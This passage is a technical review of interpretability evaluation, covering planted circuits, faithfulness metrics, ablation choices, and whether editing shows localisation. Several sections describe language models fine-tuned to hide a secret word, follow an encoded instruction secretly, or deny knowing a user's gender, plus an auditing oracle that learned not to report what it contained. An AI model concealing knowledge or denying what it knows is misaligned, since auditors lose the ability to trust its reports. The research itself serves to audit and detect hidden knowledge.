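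Learned masks were also the best methods in INJ, so no single ranking of methods holds across planted tasks. The tests differ in too many ways to say why. In INJ, methods must find the neurons that store a sentence in a fairly large model, while in the other test they must find the connections that carry out an algorithm in a tiny one. Mueller and colleagues later added a model from InterpBench to their own benchmark, which also includes models with no planted circuit.

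### Hiding a word without choosing where

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes the planted task closest to a forbidden string. The researchers trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to play a guessing game based on Taboo. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word but never says it, even if the user guesses correctly.

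The word appears nowhere in the prompts or the training data. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant gives hints and a user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The copy has to infer the word, such as "smile", from these hints. In the forbidden-word experiments the model could read the word from an instruction, but here the word must come from the weights.

Cywiński and colleagues then tried to recover the secret words. Some methods used only the text, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders used activations from layer 32 as the model gave hints. The table shows how often each method succeeded over ten prompts per model.

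| Method | Guesses per prompt | Models whose word it found at least once | Correct over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 1 | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before any game | 1 | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns | 1 | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 1 | 95% | 54.5% |
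| Logit lens | 1 | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 5 | 55% | 35% |

The interpretability methods look competitive only with five guesses. With one guess each, reading the hints found far more words. The researchers don't treat reading hints as a general solution, because a model with a hidden goal would not give clues about it. But the result means that success on this task shows little about whether looking inside the model was necessary.

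They addressed part of this in a second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which adds two other kinds of secret. One model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and another behaves as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A small auditor model is given one response, with or without extra information from a method, and guesses the secret. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where another model scored how similar the auditor's best guess was to the actual instruction.

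| Information for the auditor | Secret word, asked for a hint | Secret word, asked directly | Encoded instruction, asked directly | User's gender, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| With logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| With words from a sparse autoencoder | 84.7 | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| With feature descriptions from a sparse autoencoder | 62.4 | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
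| With text the model wrote in the user's place | not tested | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

When the model gave a hint, the logit lens doubled the auditor's success. In a control using logit-lens words from the original Gemma, which has no secret, success fell from 42.1% to 19.4%. The useful information therefore came from the training, not from the method's tendency to suggest plausible words.

Nearly every method failed on prompts that asked for the secret word directly. In their abstract, Cywiński's team call interpretability methods the most effective for the secret word, but on these prompts, having the model write the user's next message did slightly better. They suggest that a model can refuse without using the word internally at all. If so, a method that reports nothing may be correct about that response, because the weights can contain the word without it being active at the moment of measurement.

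However, some information remained in those responses. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their oracle named the secret word 21% of the time on direct questions, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Because the secret word was known, this comparison shows that the earlier methods had missed some of that information.

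### What a known secret can validate

Researchers can use a model with a secret word to test whether a method recovers the right content and how reliable the method's confidence is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) used 20 such models to compare an oracle's confidence with its accuracy, which was possible only because the right word was available for every answer.

Planting the answer can even expose a fault in the tool. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of secret-word models, expecting the oracles to become specialists. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, one trained on a model with a different secret 71%, and one trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so it had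 learned not to report information it contained. If the secret had been real rather than planted, an auditor might have concluded that the model had none.

Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word in the secret-word models almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But responses from the same trained models appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the model that keeps "moon" secret, without detecting anything about moons. Bersia and Gaintseva accept that these scores show only a reliable signature of each model. Holding out all responses from one model for every word would be a better test.

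The right answer may also need to include words related to the secret word. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that looks for tokens a fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. For the model whose secret is "smile", the method returned related words such as "selfies" and "photos", because training had taught the model to suppress "smile". A check for the exact word would mark this result wrong, although it is a useful clue to the secret.

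None of these tests can show whether a claim about location is correct. In one example from the first study, the logit lens gave "smile" a high probability around layers 30 to 37, but the model never wrote it. This suggests that something in the last layers suppresses the word. If one method attributes this to a late attention head and another to a late MLP, knowing the secret word doesn't show which is right, because Cywiński's team did not train the hiding into any particular place. They found that the models revealed the word more often in another language, which suggests that the suppression is partly tied to the English token. This is evidence about what the mechanism acts on, but the components involved are still unknown.

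A researcher could combine the two approaches by training the same behaviour into a small, chosen set of weights, much as Masiak and colleagues did with their trigger tag. Even then, the answer key would list only the weights that training changed. Those weights might pass the word to attention heads that already suppress repeated or predicted words. A method that selected those heads would have found a real part of the mechanism, even though they are not in the key.

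### Traces on unrelated text

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including six secret-word models, models trained on false facts or bad advice, and one trained to favour cats.

The method needs no knowledge of the training data. The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at the first five tokens. They converted this average into words with the logit lens and a related technique. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning, though the web text was not. When the team added the difference to the model's activations during ordinary conversations, the model produced text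 resembling its training data.

They gave these results to an AI agent, which could also put five questions to the models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. (The secret-word models were an exception, as agents without the results did well on them because the models openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.)

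Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by favouring baking-related text whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's component. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two, as expected from overfitting, but the result in the third was hard to separate from general disruption.

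The researchers tried to weaken the trace by mixing in unrelated text. They added up to 80,000 pieces of web text to the 40,000 documents about false facts used to train the models. Even 4,000 pieces weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. However, the models also learned the false facts less well. This was most obvious in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest addition removed most of the trace. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour, but they warn that other artefacts may remain.

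The secret-word models in the second study by Cywiński and colleagues follow this advice, as they were trained on ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related conversation. This should reduce the constant trace, but the word would still be present when writing a hint requires it. Bersia and Gaintseva found that the word stayed readable during hints even when half of the training data was unrelated. During off-topic conversations it was much harder to read, and in some settings the readings were barely more accurate than chance.

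How such a trace affects localisation depends on the comparison. If a researcher compares a fine-tuned model with its original, every component that carries the constant lean towards baking will appear to matter. Patching between two matched prompts within the fine-tuned model is safer, because the constant lean cancels out. The trace could still have indirect effects, for instance by making the planted topic easier for all later layers to pick up.

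### Are planted mechanisms too artificial?

Minder and colleagues found that specialised training on a wider domain left a weaker readable trace than narrow training, and that broad chat training left little or none. Developers usually teach refusal during broad training, so a method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may have depended on a signal that refusal training doesn't leave. Cywiński's team planted secrets in their models with a single round of fine-tuning, and they caution that a secret that emerges over several stages of training may be spread more widely through the model.

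How serious this is depends on what the researchers planted. The problem is probably smallest for INJ, because it changes only a small part of a real language model and its ranking of methods broadly agrees with DEL's, which uses memories the model learned naturally. Chang and colleagues also found that removing neurons across many layers erased a natural memory more effectively than removing the same number from one layer. Scattering the planted neurons, as INJ does, is therefore not obviously unrealistic, though there is no reason to expect ordinary training to choose neurons at random.

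The models in InterpBench are harder to judge. Their weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinarily trained models. When Gupta and colleagues removed whatever the automatic search had rejected, the effect on accuracy was also closer to that seen in ordinary models than the effect in compiled models was. But each model is tiny and runs only one algorithm, whereas many behaviours compete for the same components in a chat model.

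When a method fails on a planted model, the failure needs an explanation before anyone rejects the method. The very small gradients in InterpBench show that planted models can be harder than natural ones in ways that don't matter elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a minimum bar, and Gupta's team argue that a method which fails on their small models will not be faithful on large ones. These positions are reasonable if planted models differ from natural ones only by being easier. One check would be to measure the gradients in an ordinary model trained on the same program. If they are much larger there, the low score of attribution patching may be due more to the planting than to the method.

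## How are methods scored when nobody knows the true circuit?

Without a planted circuit to check against, researchers usually rely on faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. The benchmark MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, turns this into a number:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the measured output, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated.

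In an example with invented numbers, a model completes the sentence "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna gave a book to". The full model scores "Tom" 4.0 higher than "Anna", the fully ablated model scores it 0.5 higher, and a circuit of 20 heads scores it 3.3 higher. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the difference between the ablated and full models. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that left out the heads that lower the score for "Tom" could score "Tom" 7.5 higher than "Anna", which gives a faithfulness of 2.

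### One curve, two scores

Faithfulness also depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both scores are integrals over k, the proportion of connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

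Random rankings provide a baseline for these scores. A circuit that lacks a random half of the connections usually does nothing useful, so faithfulness stays near 0 up to k = 0.5. The benchmark tests no sizes between k = 0.5 and k = 1, so the measured curve rises in a straight line to 1 over that range. The area under the curve is 0.25 and the area above it is 0.75, which are the scores that random circuits got for GPT-2.

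CPR and CMD conflict when faithfulness exceeds 1, because the excess raises CPR but makes CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model do a task, and CMD for finding every component with a strong effect, including those that work against the right answer. When building circuits, they keep the components with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

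### Why this matters for a forbidden word

A component that enforces a ban lowers something, so the direction of measurement can decide whether a researcher finds it. Suppose m is the logit of "California" minus the logit of the next best answer. Under the ban, the full model gives −3. With every component patched from the prompt that forbids "Florida", it gives 4. Three components account for the difference, and for simplicity their effects add up:

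| Component | Effect on m |
|---|---|
| Strong suppressor | −6 |
| Weak suppressor | −3 |
| Opposing head | +2 |

A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring components first will start with the opposing head and leave both suppressors until last. Keeping only the opposing head gives m = 6 and a faithfulness of (6 − 4) / (−3 − 4) ≈ −0.29. Ranking by absolute value puts the strong suppressor first, and keeping only that gives a faithfulness of 0.86.

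The researcher could instead measure the next best answer minus "California". Every faithfulness value stays the same, because the sign cancels in the fraction, but the suppressors now have positive scores and are added first. The strong suppressor alone gives a faithfulness of 0.86, both suppressors give 1.29, and all three components give 1. Leaving out the opposing head for as long as possible therefore raises CPR, but CMD reaches its ideal value only when the head is included. A circuit without that head may be enough for studying how a model enforces a ban, but probably not for studying why bans fail.

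### What MIB tests

MIB's circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification (the lunch sentence), addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The altered prompt replaces the giver with a third person in the lunch sentence, changes the numbers in arithmetic, and changes the order or labels of the answers in multiple choice.

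In all of these tasks the model should produce the right answer, and the score measures how strongly it favours that answer. None of them forbids a word. The closest case to suppression is the lunch sentence, where some GPT-2 heads make the right name less likely. A method's rank in MIB is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it would find the parts of a model that suppress a forbidden word.

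Attribution patching did best on average when it averaged the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder science questions. Methods that selected whole components did worse than methods that selected connections. This is partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so a few components are enough to reach the size limit for a small circuit.

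Methods that used values from altered prompts also beat those that used average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation itself patches in values from altered prompts. So the score depends partly on how closely a method's search resembles the test.

### When the exact method loses

MIB also includes one small model that Mueller and colleagues trained with the InterpBench procedure to have a known circuit for the lunch sentence. With this model, they could check directly whether a method ranks the circuit's connections above the rest. They report this as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1.

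| Method | GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD, lower is better) | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
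| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Exact patching measures the effect that attribution patching only estimates, so its results are surprising. It had the lowest CMD in the comparison on GPT-2, but on the known circuit it did worse than random and far worse than every method that estimates it.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for exact patching's uneven results. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many connections change together. They add that the learned mask, which considers many connections at once, was not the best method either.

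Neither explanation fully fits the score of 0.28. Too few examples should make a ranking noisier and move its score towards 0.5, but at 0.28 the circuit's connections tended to rank below the others, and reversing the list would have given 0.72. Testing connections one at a time doesn't explain why exact patching scored lower than attribution patching, which has the same limitation and scored 0.73. The signs of the effects in this model may be involved, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

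The result also comes from a single model with six layers and four heads per layer. The patching-based search that did well on the models of Gupta and colleagues removes connections one after another, so it tests each connection with its earlier removals in place. This gives some support to the second explanation.

Information flow routes, which compare vectors without changing anything, did poorly on both natural models but matched the overall winner on the known circuit. Attribution patching with average values came second on the known circuit but was mediocre on GPT-2. These differences suggest that faithfulness is not a good stand-in for finding the true circuit, though one planted model is too few to say how badly the two measures disagree in general.

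### Higher scores, and what they reward

MIB has a public leaderboard with a hidden test set, and several groups have since improved on its first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit methods.

One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. On GPT-2 and the lunch sentence, its best combination reached a CPR of 2.43, against 2.39 for exact patching and 1.89 for attribution patching averaged between inputs. Another team found that a connection's score could be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. It resampled the training data, discarded connections whose sign was unstable, filled a fixed share of the circuit with positive connections, and chose the rest by size. Some of the resulting CMD scores were among the lowest. Most were between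 0.01 and 0.08, but Llama's score on multiple choice was 0.45. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task.

CMD on GPT-2 no longer separates methods well, because so many of them score 0.02 or 0.03. CPR has no upper limit, and the next large improvement was on that metric. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) introduced a method that took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

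Matryoshka attribution is a learned mask trained for many levels of sparsity at once. Earlier masks are trained for one level, so a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes has to train several masks. Each training step of Matryoshka attribution draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, blends the others towards their values on the altered prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. Because k keeps changing, the scores settle into a single ranking that works at many sizes, with each small circuit contained in the larger ones.

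A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does, not that they reproduce the model 5.6 times as well. Arora and colleagues themselves object that very high values at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others, and that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. The step from half of the connections to all of them covers half the area, although circuits that large localise very little.

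They therefore added a measure called compactness, which records how often the circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one, across circuit sizes spaced logarithmically. Matryoshka attribution also did well on compactness, but its advantage was much less clear. Depending on the units, it scored above or slightly below averaged-gradient attribution.

The following month, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presented a rival method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when patched together. The paper compared it with the released Matryoshka circuits on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. Most of Matryoshka's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka.

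Those totals correspond to an average CMD of about 0.24 and 0.92. Random circuits in MIB score between 0.68 and 0.75, so by this measure the leaderboard's winner is further from the full model than a random choice. (The random figures are for connections and the Matryoshka circuits consist of whole components, so the comparison is rough.)

Matryoshka attribution does find small circuits that work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also summarised MIB's faithfulness curves in a third way, which ignores any excess over 1 and gives small circuits more weight, and by that measure Matryoshka attribution beat JuntaLearner. But its circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because the training pushed for a strong preference and left out whatever moderates it. In a forbidden-word task, such a circuit would exaggerate the ban's effect and omit the components that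 explain why the ban sometimes fails.

The choice of summary can reverse which of two curves scores better. In an example from Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the components, and then overshot. The second ranking had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a marginally better CMD (0.05 against 0.06), but the first scored much higher on the capped, logarithmic summary (0.76 against 0.59). The first is surely more useful for localisation, because the goal is to find a small part of the model.

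### The ablation is part of the question

All these scores depend on what the researcher puts in place of the missing components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices behind every faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, which replacement values to use, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Changes that looked minor had large effects on the scores.

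Their explanation is that the ablation helps define the task. Averaging over many prompts removes what varies between them and keeps what they share. Suppose a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit with averages over prompts that each forbid some word. The averages still encode that there is a ban, so the circuit can score well without detecting it. If the researcher used zeros instead, the circuit would have to detect the ban itself.

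Seth and colleagues compared three versions of attribution patching on the lunch sentence. Each version found a GPT-2 circuit that recovered the behaviour perfectly in a patching test. When the team set everything outside the circuits to zero, the circuits scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. A researcher's choice of test would therefore determine whether the third method looked as good as the other two or looked like a failure.

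This sensitivity would matter less if the better circuit always scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of the same size. They calculated each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, then checked on new prompts which circuit in the pair more often gave the same answer as the full model (or, in a task where the model completes a date with a later year, a valid answer). Across four discovery methods, the circuit that did worse on the new prompts had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs.

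They also made pairs by editing known circuits, so that no discovery method was involved. In the date task, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the worse circuit was right about 26 percentage points less often than the better one.

Geng and colleagues argue that replacing the rest of the model changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it handles unusual inputs. They restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases of persistent misranking, and the ranking became correct in 96, which is good evidence for the mechanism in those cases. The comparison between zeros and values from other prompts is less fair, because the check on new prompts also used values from other prompts, so zeros were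 bound to agree with it less often.

### The same method, another sample

The circuit a method finds can also change when only the prompts change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and repeated the search on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

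The average was 0.56 across three tasks and three models. At that average, two circuits of 100 connections each would have 72 in common. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average exceeds 0.8.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When measured exactly, the effect of each connection in GPT-2 often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Attribution patching added more noise, and the standard deviation then often exceeded the mean. Because only the top-scoring connections are selected, small differences in these scores can produce different circuits.

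The method's settings mattered even more. In the date task on a small Llama model, two configurations of the same method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. But the circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts, so a score based on behaviour alone gives no reason to choose between them.

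Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish the variance that better methods can fix from the variance they can't. Attribution patching with averaged gradients weights every point between the two inputs equally, even though an activation may change quickly over one stretch and hardly at all over another. Wu's team instead weighted each gradient by how much the activation changes at that point. The resulting circuits were at least as stable across samples, and often more so, with similar faithfulness.

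Rewording the prompts was a harder problem. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each sentence in a grammar task separately. In GPT-2, these circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can list every way of wording its prompts.

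The overlap alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Méloux and colleagues got an average Jaccard index of 0.80 after paraphrasing, perhaps because they averaged over whole datasets instead of treating each sentence separately. Makou and colleagues had also found that different circuits for common and rare words could largely substitute for each other. To show that a model uses different mechanisms for two templates, a researcher would need to test each circuit on the other template's prompts as well as compare the circuits' connections. For a forbidden word, that would mean finding a circuit with "You may not say" and testing it on "Avoid the word".

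Wu and colleagues are less concerned about another kind of variation, in which a circuit that is faithful on average scores very badly on a single prompt. For one sentence, the distance |1 − f| was 0.27 with 31 connections, then rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. They traced such extremes mainly to the formula's denominator, m(N) − m(∅), which is close to zero when the full model's output barely changes between the two prompts. Dividing by it then turns a small error into a large distance.

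Failed bans would have this problem. Suppose the ban on "California" lowers m only from 4.0 to 3.9, and a circuit lowers it to 3.5. The circuit is off by only 0.4, but its faithfulness is (3.5 − 4.0) / (3.9 − 4.0) = 5. Discarding such prompts would remove the failures that a researcher may most want to explain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the outputs over all prompts before dividing, which stops one prompt with a small effect from dominating the score. If only the failures are scored, even the average effect may be small, so the plain difference in logits is easier to interpret.

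## If changing a component changes the behaviour, has the behaviour been located?

Instead of scoring a circuit's faithfulness, many researchers support a claim about location with a single successful edit. For a forbidden word, the argument would run like this:

1. A method selects some components, say 16 attention heads, as the place where the model enforces the ban.
2. An edit to those heads changes the behaviour as expected, so the model says "California" despite the ban.
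3. The edit would probably have failed if the model enforced the ban somewhere else.
4. The model therefore enforces the ban in those heads.

Researchers test the second premise and usually leave the third unstated, but the third determines how much evidence the test provides. If an edit works 95% of the time at both the right place and a wrong one, its success is no evidence of location. The base-rate test showed the same problem with attention patterns.

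### Truthfulness in 16 heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the third premise on truthfulness. They repeated an earlier experiment with Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

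The standard edit adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output while the model generates text. The vector points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Wang and Veitch multiplied a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, because a model can avoid false answers by declining every question. Editing the selected heads worked clearly better than editing 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

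That control favoured the selected heads, because the probes and the edit rely on the same activations. If a probe can't separate true from false answers at some head, the difference between the two averages there may be mostly noise. The edit would then be weak even if the head could strongly affect the behaviour.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. If x is the residual stream after a layer's attention block, the two edits are

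standard: x + α · Σ W_h θ_h

optimised: x + (a · o) · Σ W_h b_h

Here W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream, θ_h is the fixed vector and α is its strength. In the optimised version, the vectors b_h are learned and are zero outside the selected heads. The parameter a is also learned, and it determines how strong the edit is, given o, the outputs of all the heads in the layer.

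The optimised edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the matrices W in every layer. But it often worked as well at the random sets of heads, including those that had seemed useless under the standard edit. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

So the third premise fails. If the 24 sampled heads are representative, about 200 heads in the model would each pass the test alone, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. The single-head result is somewhat less striking than it sounds, because the strength of the edit can depend on all 32 heads in the layer and training could adjust 4,224 numbers (128 in b_h and 4,096 in a). The choice of head still made some difference, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full fine-tuning.

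The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, not by the text it generates. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might affect what the model "knows" more than what it generates, but they don't treat this as rigorous evidence.

They also conclude that truthfulness does not appear to be localisable, which goes further than the experiment supports. If later layers respond to a "truthful" direction in the residual stream, training could make many earlier heads write that direction, regardless of which heads normally do so. The edits would then fail to identify the heads that normally write it, even if such heads exist.

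The answer depends largely on what "located" means. In the ICLR Blogposts version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch note that a successful edit trivially shows that editing that place can change the behaviour. Someone who wanted to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads would also need to know that those heads are the only ones involved, or at least that they are necessary. There may be useful meanings in between, but Wang and Veitch see none that would let a location count if it did no better than a random one.

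### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that successfully editing a fact is different from locating it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching, which measures how much of the right answer's probability each layer can restore. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gave a false answer.

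A strong trace at a layer did not reliably predict a successful edit there, although it should if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding trace strength raised this only to 94.8%.

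Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the trace had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some do. On their reading, tracing finds where the model carries the information, while editing finds where a change can override it.

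### Patching along an unused path

An edit can even succeed through a path that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a researcher patches one direction within a component instead of the whole component. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

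output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input, but nothing reads it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third does any work. Now take a run with x = 1 and patch it from a run with x = 5, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

difference along v = (4, 0, 4) · v = 4/√2

patched h = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) · v = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is exactly what a successful patch should give, even though h₃ never changed. The patch used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

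Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the model, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%, which would be strange if the layer normally carried this information. They could still find such a direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

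A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%, so patching a single direction can also give sound results. Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME's edits are roughly equivalent to interventions on one direction. This may explain Hase's result, since an edit could activate an unused path in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They regard it as a fact about representations spread over many neurons, and note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They also show that removing the unread part of a direction can lead researchers to reject a sound one. In the three-unit network, removing it cuts the output of a patch along h₃ from 5 to 1.8, but this figure depends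 on scale. Rescaling the remaining direction to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the check can't distinguish the two in such a small network. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because the whole-layer patch supports the same conclusion without this step.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how readily optimised patches use pathways that the model itself does not use. They planted such pathways in four language models, then trained directions for patching that would change the model's choice between "he" and "she". For the three most easily detected kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of the successful patches depended mainly on the planted pathway.

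In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. This offers limited reassurance, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that how much an abnormal route matters also depends on the claim. An abnormal route may be acceptable if a researcher claims only that a direction can control the output, but not if the claim is about how the model normally produces it.

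### Why removal is a stricter test

Optimised edits can create a behaviour that the component had no part in. Ablation leaves much less room for this. Setting a head to zero involves no training, so a researcher can't adjust thousands of numbers until "California" appears. If the word returns after ablating 16 selected heads, but not after ablating random ones, the selected heads were probably helping to suppress it.

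The test is strict because nothing is tuned, so an edit trained to remove something lacks this advantage. Hase and colleagues also trained weights to erase facts, and the trace again barely predicted where this worked.

### When other components compensate

Removal can miss components that matter because other components may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which disabling one attention layer increased the effect of another. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot.

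Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three GPT-2 Small heads that copy the right name in the indirect-object task lowers that name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

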